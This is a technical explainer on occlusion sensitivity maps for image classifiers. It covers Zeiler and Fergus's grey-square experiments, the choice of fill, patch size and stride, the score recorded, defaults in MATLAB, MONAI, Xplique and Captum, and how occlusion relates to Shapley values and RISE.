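# Occlusion sensitivity maps for image classifiers and the choice of occluding patch

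## What an occlusion map shows and where the method came from

An occlusion map shows which parts of an image a classifier depends on. To make one, a researcher covers a small region of the image with a patch, usually a plain square, runs the classifier again and records how far the score of one class drops. The researcher then moves the patch slightly and repeats the process until it has covered the whole image. The map plots each drop at the patch's position, so large values mark the regions the classifier relied on. Occlusion maps are one of many attribution methods, which give each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. They are among the simplest because they require no access to the inside of the classifier. The usual reference for them is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University. A somewhat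 shortened version appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014.

### Pixels, logits and probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 to 255. Black is three zeros, white is three 255s, and a grey is any three equal numbers in between. No value in that range marks a pixel as missing, which causes much of the trouble with occlusion maps.

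A classifier is a function from such an array to a list of scores, one per class. The classifier that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs they trained it on.

The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, negative ones included. A final step called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and all of them sum to one:

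$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class *c* and $p_c$ is its probability. An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the two do not always move together. Suppose a change to the picture raises the logit for dog to 2.2 but leaves the logit for chicken the same. The probability of chicken then falls from 0.69 to 0.43, although the evidence for chicken has not changed. So a drop in probability can mean either that the evidence for the class fell or that the evidence for another class rose.

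### Filters and tokens

A convolutional network processes the array with filters, which are small grids of learned weights that slide across the image. At each stop, a filter produces one number, which is large where the pixels underneath match the pattern in the weights. The grid of those numbers is a feature map. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. Later layers slide their filters over the feature maps of the layer below, and pooling steps in between keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The maps therefore get smaller in later layers, while each entry depends on a larger area of the image. In this network, layer 2 responds to corners and colour edges, layer 4 to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5, the last convolutional layer, to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs.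 Layer 5 outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 entries. Two fully connected layers and a softmax layer turn those 9,216 numbers into class probabilities.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into equal square tiles and turns the pixels of each tile into a vector by a learned linear map. It then adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the tile sat in the image. The sum of the two vectors is called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into tiles of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. From the first layer on, self-attention lets every token draw on every other token. Convolutional networks have the relation between neighbouring pixels built into each layer, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from its training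 data.

Neither design includes information about where the object is in a picture. In ordinary training, each image has one label, and the network can learn to use any pixels that help predict it. If most photographs of some dog breed show a lawn, the network may use the lawn to identify the breed. A classifier can therefore be right on every test photograph while relying on something irrelevant, which is why it is useful to know which region a prediction depends on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Removing the owner shows how much the prediction depended on the presence of a human, and removing the snout, body or paws shows which part of the dog was critical.

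### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus mainly wanted to see what the middle layers of a network respond to. Their tool, a deconvolutional network, traces a single strong activation in a feature map back to the pattern of pixels that caused it. The images that most strongly activated one feature map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but projecting the activations back to pixels showed that the map was responding to grass in the background and not to the objects in front.

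So the network did carry information about surroundings. Whether its classifications rested on that information was another matter, and Zeiler and Fergus put the question plainly: does the model identify the location of the object, or does it just use the context? To find out, they moved a grey square over three test images and recorded three things at every position:

- the probability of the correct class;
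- the most probable label, whatever it was;
- the total activity in one feature map of layer 5, namely the map with the strongest response to the uncovered image.

They plotted the probability itself rather than the drop in probability, so the important places in their pictures are the low ones, coloured blue. A reader used to later maps can easily read such a picture backwards. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) therefore reminds readers that the colour at each place shows the result when that place is covered.

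The first image shows a Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, with a ball. The strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, that map's activity fell, and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. The most probable label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was still in view. In the version Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, the key to the label map also lists two other breeds, Keeshond and Pekinese.

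In the second image, whose correct label is "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. As the square moved, the predicted label varied among "car wheel", "racer", "cab" and "police van", all reasonable labels for a photograph of part of a car.

The third image, an Afghan hound, contains several objects, and here too the measurements disagreed. The strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps at once, so the most active one need not decide the class. The network was also least confident on this image. The colour scale for its probability map stops at 0.25, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 for the other two, and ten different labels ranked first at one or more patch positions.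 Five are dog breeds, four are things people wear (mortarboard, academic gown, fur coat, neck brace), and the last is "ice lolly", which *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* singles out as a sign that the image needs further investigation. Because the probability of the correct class was already low, a small change anywhere in the picture could plausibly put another class on top, so the label map for the hound deserves less weight than the one for the Pomeranian.

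Zeiler and Fergus recorded from layer 5 to check whether their deconvolutional pictures were accurate. They reasoned that if a picture really shows what excites a feature map, covering that part of the image should reduce the map's activity, and it did. The car and hound examples also show that a strong response inside a network is poor evidence of what the class score depends on. Covering part of the image and reading off the score tests that dependence directly.

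Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects within the scene, and that it is highly sensitive to local structure and does not rely on broad context alone. The claim about local structure and context seems well founded, at least for these pictures. If the network had recognised the Pomeranian by its surroundings, hiding the face would not have changed its answer to "tennis ball". But "localises" is too strong a word for what the maps show. The square is too small to hide something as large as a lawn, so the experiment is better at detecting dependence on compact things, such as a face, than on diffuse ones. It also covers only three images, with no count over a larger set. Zeiler and Fergus do not give the size of the square, its stride (the number of pixels it moves between positions) or the exact shade of grey, so nobody can reproduce the maps precisely from the paper.

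### The same eye in five dogs

The 2013 version includes another occlusion experiment that the conference paper omits. It tests whether the network implicitly matches corresponding parts across photographs, such as the left eye in each, without being explicitly trained to do so.

Zeiler and Fergus drew five images of dogs at random, all seen from the front, and covered the same part of the face in each. For every image *i* they took the list of feature values at layer *l* before covering, $x_i^l$, and after, $\tilde{x}_i^l$, and subtracted:

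$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

They kept only the sign of each difference, which shows whether covering the part pushed a feature up or down. Then they compared the lists of signs for every pair of dogs by Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists disagree. If hiding the left eye changes most features in the same direction for all five dogs, the distances are small. For comparison, they also covered random parts of the dogs.

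| Part covered | Disagreement at layer 5 | Disagreement at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes are clearly more consistent than random parts. The nose is too on average, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the random parts. At layer 7, the difference almost disappears, which Zeiler and Fergus suggest may be because the upper layers are separating one breed from another. Five dogs make only ten pairs, so the data can't support much more than the "some degree of correspondence" they report.

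Unlike the three sliding-square maps, this design also covers random parts, which gives some idea of the effect of covering in general, apart from the effect of covering eyes in particular. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of an effect comes from hiding what was there and how much from adding the square.

### Removing and replacing

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) treats moving a grey square over a picture as the prime example of a class of methods that modify the input and measure what changes. It also describes a 2014 variation in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the plain grey with random pixel values. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that estimate the influence of a feature by removing it from a model, some of them older than Zeiler and Fergus's. A feature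 here is any part of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age.

For images, "removing" is a generous word. Delete a word from a sentence and a shorter sentence remains. Delete a square from an array of pixels and a convolutional network cannot run at all, because its filters have to slide over a complete grid. Covert and colleagues make the gap precise. What one would like is a function *F* that takes only the pixels that remain, $x_S$, and whose output stays the same whatever the missing pixels were. What one has is the classifier *f*, which requires every pixel. The way across is to put some values *r* in the empty places:

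$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r)$$

This *F* ignores the original content of the covered region, as it should, but it depends on *r*, which the researcher chooses. The values in *r* are the fill, and every occlusion map made this way has one.

The colour produced by setting pixels to zero depends on how the classifier's inputs are prepared. Covert and colleagues describe the method of Zeiler and Fergus as setting pixels to zero, while the original paper describes a grey square. Both descriptions may be right. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so a zero entering their network stands for an average pixel, and the average of a million photographs is grey. In a classifier that takes raw pixel values, zero is black.

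Vision transformers partly avoid the need to choose a fill for the occluded region. Their input is a set of tokens, each encoded with its position, so Jain and colleagues could delete a region's tokens without replacing them and run the network on the rest. The deleted region has to follow the grid of image tiles, and the method does not carry over to convolutional networks.

Covering a region makes two changes at once. In the Pomeranian picture, it removes the dog's face and adds a grey square, and the drop in the class score reflects both. There is some reason to think that losing the face caused most of the drop, because the new label named an object that was already in the picture, but the probability map alone could not have shown this. A different fill would not be neutral either. A grey square over a grey wall changes the image very little, however much the class score depends on the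 wall, and a black square has the same problem with shadows. Jain and colleagues list black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region among the usual substitutes, and they see no clear justification for treating any of them as a good stand-in for a missing region.

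## How the map is computed, step by step

Let $x$ be the image, $f(x)$ its class score, $P$ the pixels under the patch at one position, and $b$ the fill the researcher has chosen.

1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and keep $f(x)$.
2. Copy the image and overwrite the pixels in $P$ with $b$. The result is the covered image, $x_{P \leftarrow b}$.
3. Run the classifier on the covered image and read off the score of the same class.
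4. Store the drop, $d(P)$.
5. Move the patch by one stride and repeat steps 2 to 4 on a fresh copy, until the patch has visited every position.
6. Turn the stored drops into a picture.

The drop in step 4 is a subtraction:

$$d(P) = f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow b})$$

Step 5 starts from a fresh copy, so only one patch is missing at a time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give the same formula and point out that the drop measures what a region adds when the rest of the image is visible, and leaves out all other combinations of visible and hidden regions.

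### From nine drops to sixteen pixels

Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels and a patch of 2 by 2 that moves one pixel at a time. The patch fits in three places across and three down, so nine covered images go through the classifier. Suppose the untouched image gets a probability of 0.90 and the covered ones get the probabilities on the left, laid out by the position of the patch. Subtracting each from 0.90 gives the drops on the right:

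$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.85 & 0.89 \\ 0.70 & 0.30 & 0.75 \\ 0.86 & 0.80 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.05 & 0.01 \\ 0.20 & 0.60 & 0.15 \\ 0.04 & 0.10 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.60 in the middle belongs to the patch that hides the four central pixels.

The nine drops add up to 1.19, more than the original score of 0.90, so they are not shares of that score. The four corner positions together cover the whole image without overlapping, but their drops add up to only 0.09.

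That leaves nine numbers for sixteen pixels. One way to draw them is to place each drop at the centre of its patch, which gives a 3 by 3 map, and then enlarge the map to the size of the image. A patch with an even width has no central pixel, so the drop can be slightly off centre. Older documentation for MONAI, a software library for medical images, therefore advised users to make the patch size and the stride both odd or both even.

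The other way is to give each pixel the average of the drops from all the patches that covered it. Only one patch position reaches the top left pixel, so that pixel gets 0.02. Four positions reach the pixel one step diagonally inward:

$$\frac{0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60}{4} = 0.2175$$

Doing the same for every pixel gives the full map:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.035 & 0.03 & 0.01 \\ 0.11 & 0.2175 & 0.2025 & 0.08 \\ 0.12 & 0.235 & 0.2175 & 0.085 \\ 0.04 & 0.07 & 0.06 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

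Averaging blurs the result. The largest drop was 0.60, but no pixel gets more than 0.235, because each central pixel also lies under three patches that caused smaller drops. A pixel's value is the average drop across the patches that covered it, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding that pixel alone. No run in the example hid just one pixel, and doing so might well have changed nothing.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues average this way in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), as does Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch networks. Some methods add without averaging. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), Valois, Niinuma and Fukui record a quantity other than the drop, add it to every pixel the patch covered, and divide the finished map by its total. This division rescales the map but can't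 correct for some pixels being covered more often than others. If all nine drops in the example were 0.10, the averaged map would be flat. A map of sums would show 0.10 in the corners, 0.20 along the edges and 0.40 in the middle, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies most on the centre.

Coverage can also be uneven away from the borders. According to the documentation for *SlidingWindow* in XAITK, another attribution library, this happens whenever the stride doesn't divide the patch width evenly. With its default patch of 50 pixels and stride of 20, some interior pixels lie under four patches and others under six or nine. A stride larger than the patch leaves strips that no patch covers, and Captum does not allow one.

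### Borders and enlargement

Patches rarely fit the image exactly. Captum starts in the top left corner and moves the patch until it has covered the full width, cutting off the last patch if necessary. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 20 takes eleven positions, and the last one covers only 24 columns. The drop in score at that position isn't quite comparable with the others because the patch is smaller.

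MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* page describes two settings for how MATLAB places patches at the edges of an image. One centres the first patch on the corner of the image, so only about a quarter of that patch lies inside. The other keeps every patch at full size and skips any position where the patch would stick out, which can leave a thin strip at the far edge untested. For a 224-pixel image and MATLAB's default sizes, the strip is three pixels wide. A blank border in a map made with the second setting may therefore mean that the patch never covered that area.

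MATLAB then enlarges the grid of drops to the size of the image, either by repeating the nearest value or by bicubic interpolation, which draws a smooth surface through the grid points. With the default sizes, a map of 50,176 pixels is computed from roughly a hundred measurements. The fine contours between them come from the interpolation and carry no information about the classifier. Users can turn off the enlargement to see the grid as measured.

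### Which score to record

The formula leaves open what $f$ returns. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, while Sarpong and Commey define $f$ as the logit. Two further options start from the probability. The relative drop divides the drop by the original probability $p$, so with $p'$ for the probability of the covered image it is

$$1 - \frac{p'}{p}$$

The log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, compare the probability of the class with the probability of everything else, and the map then records how far this value falls. The four rows below show how much these measures can differ for the same change.

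| Probability before and after covering | Drop | Relative drop | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3.04 |
| 0.09 to 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.500 to 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

The last two rows have the same drop in probability. In the third, the combined probability of the other classes rose tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, while in the fourth it barely changed in relative terms. Softmax maps large differences between logits to probabilities just below 1, so a classifier that is very sure of its answer can lose a lot of evidence with little change in its probability. A probability map for such an image may be almost blank. This correctly shows that covering those regions left the answer in place, but it doesn't show which of them carried the most evidence.

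The relative drop divides each drop by the classifier's original probability for the class. For a single image and class, that probability is the same at every patch position, so the division doesn't change the map's pattern. The relative drop is useful for comparing images, because a plain drop can't exceed the original probability. It makes no sense for logits, which can be zero or negative.

Zintgraf and colleagues record log-odds, with logarithms to base 2, so their numbers are about 1.44 times those in the table. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the log-odds infinite. To prevent this they first replace each $p$ with

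$$\frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. For most probabilities the correction is negligible. Close to 1 it isn't: with 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, it shrinks the 2.31 in the third row to about 1.82.

Log-odds still mix two kinds of change. Dividing the softmax formula for class $c$ by the sum of the same formula over all the other classes cancels the shared denominator and leaves

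$$\ln \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

The log-odds fall if the class's own logit $z_c$ falls or another class's logit rises. In the earlier example, where only the logit for dog rose, a logit map for chicken would show a drop of 0, a probability map about 0.25 and a log-odds map about 1.06.

Zintgraf and colleagues show the effect in a photograph of elephants, where the three highest-scoring classes are all kinds of elephant. They mapped each class for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, once before softmax and once after. Before softmax the three maps look alike, since the same features identify any elephant. After softmax they differ, and they show that the classifier uses the ears to distinguish the three classes. Both sets of maps are correct, but the first shows the evidence for an elephant of any kind, while the second shows the evidence for one kind over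 the others.

The logit can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a patch lowers every logit by 3, a logit map shows a drop of 3 there even though the probabilities stay the same. Log-odds are probably better for finding which regions the decision depends on, since they ignore a shift common to all classes and don't flatten out as the probability nears 1. The logit is better for measuring the evidence for one class alone. A single run returns the scores of every class, so computing both takes almost no extra computation.

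### When covering a region raises the score

The drop is negative when the class score rises after the patch hides a region. Zintgraf and colleagues interpret such a region as evidence against the class. In their map for a photograph that GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, labels "cockatoo", the bird's face is evidence for the label and parts of its body are evidence against it. They think the body most likely counted as evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

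MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* applies the same network to a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. GoogLeNet has no class for this cross. Its top prediction is miniature poodle, with a probability of only 0.23, and Tibetan terrier is also among its top three. Covering Laika's head, back or ears lowers the score for miniature poodle, while covering her mouth or legs raises it. Separate maps for the top three classes suggest that this is because the network treats her back as evidence for the two poodle classes, and her mouth and ears as evidence for the terrier.

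MathWorks then predicted from the maps that the network would classify a photograph showing more of Laika's face as a Tibetan terrier. It did so with a second photograph, and the map again highlighted the nose and mouth. This is better support than a map usually gets, because the prediction could have failed. But one more picture of one dog isn't enough to show that the network will misclassify her face "consistently".

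The meaning of a negative value also depends on whether the map shows probabilities or logits. Laika's map shows probabilities, so its negative regions may reflect changes in the terrier score more than changes in the poodle score. A map of logits would separate the two. The patch itself can also raise a score if the classifier responds to the square as if it were part of an object.

### The cost in runs

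Every position of the patch costs one run of the classifier. For a square image of width $W$, a patch of width $k$ and a stride $s$ that fits exactly, the number of positions is

$$\left(\frac{W-k}{s} + 1\right)^2$$

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, the patch has 13 positions in each direction, so the classifier runs 169 times, plus once on the untouched image. At a stride of 1, there are 193 positions in each direction and 37,249 runs. On a machine that classifies 100 images a second, the first map takes less than two seconds and the second more than six minutes. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, or multiplies it by about eight for a three-dimensional medical scan.

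In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret treats one position per pixel as the ideal, but his own examples use a stride of 2 with a 32-pixel patch, which would take 9,409 runs on a 224-pixel image. The method of Zintgraf and colleagues takes far more computation because it tries ten different fills at every position. With a 10-pixel patch and a stride of 1, it needs 462,250 runs for a 224-pixel image. They report an average of 30 minutes per image for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, a larger network, on a graphics processor. A gradient map, which measures how the class score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the size of the image.

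The covered images don't depend on one another, so the software can send many through the network at once. This saves time but uses more memory, and the number of runs stays the same. Each run gives a score for every class, so maps for a thousand classes need no more runs than a map for one.

### Defaults in current software

Users often leave these settings at the software's defaults. The table gives the documented defaults of four packages: the three already mentioned and Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity*, a function for TensorFlow models.

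| Software | Patch | Stride | Fill | Recorded quantity | Important regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB, by MathWorks | 20% of image width and height | 10% of image width and height | average of each colour channel | change in a chosen output; for classification, the softmax probability | high |
| MONAI | 16 pixels | 12 pixels (overlap of a quarter) | pixel values fade to 0 at the patch's centre | probability of the covered image | low |
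| Xplique | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 0 | change in the model's output; the documented formula uses the logit | high |
| Captum | none, the user must set it | 1 pixel | 0 | change in whatever the given function returns | direction not stated |

On a 224-pixel image, the default settings require about 100 network runs in MATLAB, 360 in MONAI and 5,500 in Xplique. Captum needs 37,249 if the user sets a 32-pixel patch and keeps the default stride, and by default it sends the covered images through the network one at a time. A map made with "default settings" can therefore be coarse in one package and dense in another. The packages also fill the patch differently, which changes the effect on dark or even-coloured regions.

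The most direct confusion arises because implementations differ in whether high or low values mark important regions. MathWorks subtracts the score for the covered image from the original score, so high values in a MATLAB map mark the regions the classifier depends on. Like Zeiler and Fergus, MONAI stores the probability for the covered image without subtracting anything, so low values mark the important regions. Its documentation describes these values as "more negative", which can only mean lower, since a probability is never negative. An early version of MONAI did subtract and marked important regions with high values, so maps from different versions can have opposite meanings. The occlusion sensitivity function in MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, also uses high values for important regions.

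Captum's documentation mentions only a difference in output, without giving its direction. You can check the direction in any package by replacing the classifier with a function that returns the brightness of one pixel, covering the image with black, and seeing whether that pixel comes out high or low.

Xplique's formula uses the score before softmax, but its function uses the output of whatever model it receives. If that model ends in a softmax layer, the map records drops in probability, which the user may not expect.

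By default, MONAI applies softmax when the image has more than one colour channel. When it has only one, MONAI applies a sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. The number of classes doesn't affect this choice. A greyscale scan with three classes, as in the documentation's own example, therefore gets three values that need not sum to one, each of which depends only on its own class's logit. If the image is in colour and the network has a single output, the map is the same everywhere, because the softmax of one number is always 1. Users can avoid both problems by passing MONAI the function they want.

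In Captum, the patch for a colour image also has a size in the colour dimension, which is easy to set incorrectly. A patch of 3 by 32 by 32 hides a square completely. A patch of 1 by 32 by 32 removes red, green and blue in separate runs, which triples the number of runs, and no run hides the whole region from the classifier because the other two colours remain.

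## Patch size, stride and evidence found in more than one place

Patch size can determine whether an occlusion map shows anything at all. A 10-pixel square hides 0.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. On a dog's face, it might cover one eye but leave the other eye, the nose and the ears visible, and a good classifier will probably still recognise the dog. The drop in its score is then close to zero, even though the classifier relies on the face.

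A large patch can hide too much at once. A 90-pixel square covers 16% of the image, which may include the dog's face, its collar and some of the lawn, and the drop in score doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Large patches also blur the map. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel. Only patches that cover it lower the score, all by the same amount. If the map places each drop at the centre of its patch, the pixel appears as a solid square as wide as the patch. If the map averages the drops over the pixels they cover, with a stride of 1, the pixel becomes a peak that fades to zero one patch width away. A 35-pixel patch then turns one pixel into a mark 69 pixels wide.

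Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared several patch sizes in *Grad-CAM*. Their method builds a coarse map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and they used occlusion maps for comparison. In an appendix, they mapped the class "tiger cat" for a photograph of a cat and a dog, using squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. They preferred 35 as a "good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance".

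Selvaraju and colleagues made this judgement by eye, from how sharp and smooth the maps looked. They did not measure whether the 35-pixel map matched the classifier's behaviour better than the others. They also show the comparison for only one cat, and a smaller square might well have worked better for a cat half as large in the frame. Other researchers have chosen quite different sizes. Valois and colleagues, for example, used 64-pixel squares on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

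Comparing maps made with several patch sizes is safer than relying on one. If a region matters at every size, the evidence there is probably compact. If it matters only with a large patch, the evidence may be spread out, or there may be more than one copy of it nearby.

### What a smaller stride adds

A smaller stride adds measurements between the existing ones. This helps to locate a small, isolated feature, because the drop begins when the patch reaches the feature and ends when the patch leaves it. It also makes it more likely that some patch covers the whole feature. Away from the image borders, a patch of width $k$ is certain to cover a feature of width $w$ completely at some position if the stride $s$ satisfies

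$$s \leq k - w + 1$$

A 35-pixel patch is certain to cover the full width of a 20-pixel feature at some position only if the stride is at most 16 pixels. With a stride of 35, the patches leave no gaps, but the feature may lie across the border between two of them. Each patch then hides only part of the feature, and the visible part may be enough for the classification.

Below that limit, the benefit of a smaller stride shrinks quickly. At a stride of 1, neighbouring positions of a 35-pixel patch share 97% of their pixels, so they measure almost the same thing. The map looks smoother and takes many more runs, but every run still hides 1,225 pixels. Changing the stride does not test what would happen if the patch hid only 100 of them, or if it hid two distant parts of the image at once.

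### Either region, or both

Two toy classifiers show why hiding distant parts together matters. The output of each depends on two regions of an image, A and B, and is either 1 or 0. The OR classifier returns 1 if at least one region is visible. A real classifier might behave like this on a photograph of two Pomeranians, since either dog is enough for the label. The AND classifier returns 1 only if both regions are visible, as a classifier for "tennis" might if it needed a racket and a ball. Both examples assume that the fill itself provides no evidence.

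Let $v$ be the score for a given set of visible regions. For the OR classifier, the drop from covering A is

$$v(A,B) - v(B) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The drop for B is also 0, so the map is blank. A classifier that returned 1 for every possible image would produce the same map. Covering the whole image distinguishes the two classifiers, because only the OR classifier's score falls to 0.

A patch that covers both regions changes the drop to 1. A larger square may be enough if the two dogs sit side by side, but if they sit at opposite edges of the photograph, a square that hides both also hides nearly everything between them.

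For the AND classifier, covering A lowers the score by 1, and so does covering B. The two drops add up to 2, although covering both regions at once lowers the score by only 1. Both drops are correct, because the classifier fails if either region is missing.

The same thing happens within a single object. A small patch on a dog's face doesn't lower the score because the uncovered part of the face is enough to keep it high, so the parts of the face behave like the OR classifier's regions. In the previous section's 4 by 4 example, the four corner drops also added up to very little because each corner patch hid only one of the four central pixels, and the other three were nearly enough to keep the score high.

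One check that takes little compute is to add up the drops in the classifier's score from non-overlapping patches that together cover the image, then compare the total with the drop from covering the whole image at once. A much smaller total suggests repeated evidence, and a much larger one suggests that the classifier needs some parts together. The check isn't conclusive, because an image can contain both and their effects on the total can cancel out.

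### The Shapley value

The Shapley value takes account of the combinations that occlusion leaves out. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players, and it divides a joint result among those who produced it. For an image, start with every region covered and uncover them one at a time in random order. Record how much the score rises when region *i* appears, and average this rise over all possible orders. With $n$ regions, the set $N$ of all of them, and $S$ standing for the regions already visible, the result is

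$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The drop is the bracket for just one choice of $S$, the one in which every other region is visible. In the Shapley value this case has a weight of $1/n$. With two regions there are only two cases:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr]$$

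This is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for the OR classifier and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ for the AND classifier. Region B also gets ½ for each classifier, so the two values add up to 1, the full difference in score between the uncovered and the fully covered image. Shapley values always add up to this difference, while drops generally don't.

But the Shapley value gives the same answer for two classifiers that behave very differently. The drops do tell them apart, at 0 and 0 for one and 1 and 1 for the other. Valois and colleagues describe another measure, taken from research on causation, that separates them without leaving the OR map blank. They define it for single pixels, but it works for regions too. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other regions that one must hide first, without changing the output, so that hiding this region does change it. The region's responsibility is then

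$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

In the OR classifier, A matters only once B is occluded, so $k$ is 1 and the responsibility is ½. With three equally good dogs, it would be ⅓. In the AND classifier, A matters even when B is visible, so its responsibility is 1. The table also includes a third toy classifier, whose score is 0.7 for A plus 0.3 for B.

| Classifier | Drop for A and for B | Drop with both covered | Shapley value of A and of B | Responsibility of A and of B |
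|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Additive | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and 1 |

Responsibility does not measure the size of an effect, as the last row shows, so none of the three measures is enough alone. The Shapley value also requires far too much computation to calculate exactly. An image cut into 196 tiles has about $10^{59}$ combinations of visible and hidden tiles, so researchers estimate the value from a sample of these combinations.

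Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single combination of features. They say the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside, and biased otherwise. The toy classifiers show that neither claim holds for a given image.

Suppose that A and B turn up in photographs independently, like the results of two coin tosses. In a photograph that contains both, the OR classifier still gives a drop of 0 and a Shapley value of ½, so independence isn't sufficient. Now suppose that A and B always appear together, and use the additive classifier with a fixed fill. The drops still equal the Shapley values, so independence isn't necessary either. Subtracting the formula for $\phi_A$ from the drop $d(A)$ gives the actual condition for two regions:

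$$d(A) - \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures the interaction between the regions. It is −1 for the OR classifier, +1 for the AND classifier and 0 for the additive one. With more regions, the drop equals the Shapley value if the score is a sum of two parts, one depending only on the patch and the other only on the rest of the image. This additivity is a property of the classifier, and with a fixed fill it does not depend on how often things appear together in photographs.

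Independence does matter when choosing how to fill the hidden region. One can average the score over random content, or only over content that fits the visible part of the image. Sarpong and Commey correctly note elsewhere in their survey that these two averages generally agree only when features are independent. They may have misapplied that point in their statement about occlusion.

### Random masks

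Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed a method in *RISE* (2018) that hides many parts of the image at once. RISE draws a coarse grid and randomly keeps or hides each cell, usually with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a small random amount and multiplies the image by it, so that the hidden parts fade to black. After thousands of such masks, the value at pixel *i* is

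$$a_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M)\,M_i\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the random mask, $M_i$ is its value at pixel $i$, $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over masks. Covert and colleagues show that, if we ignore the masks' soft edges, $a_i$ is the mean score over all masks that leave pixel $i$ visible, so it is neither a drop in score nor a Shapley value.

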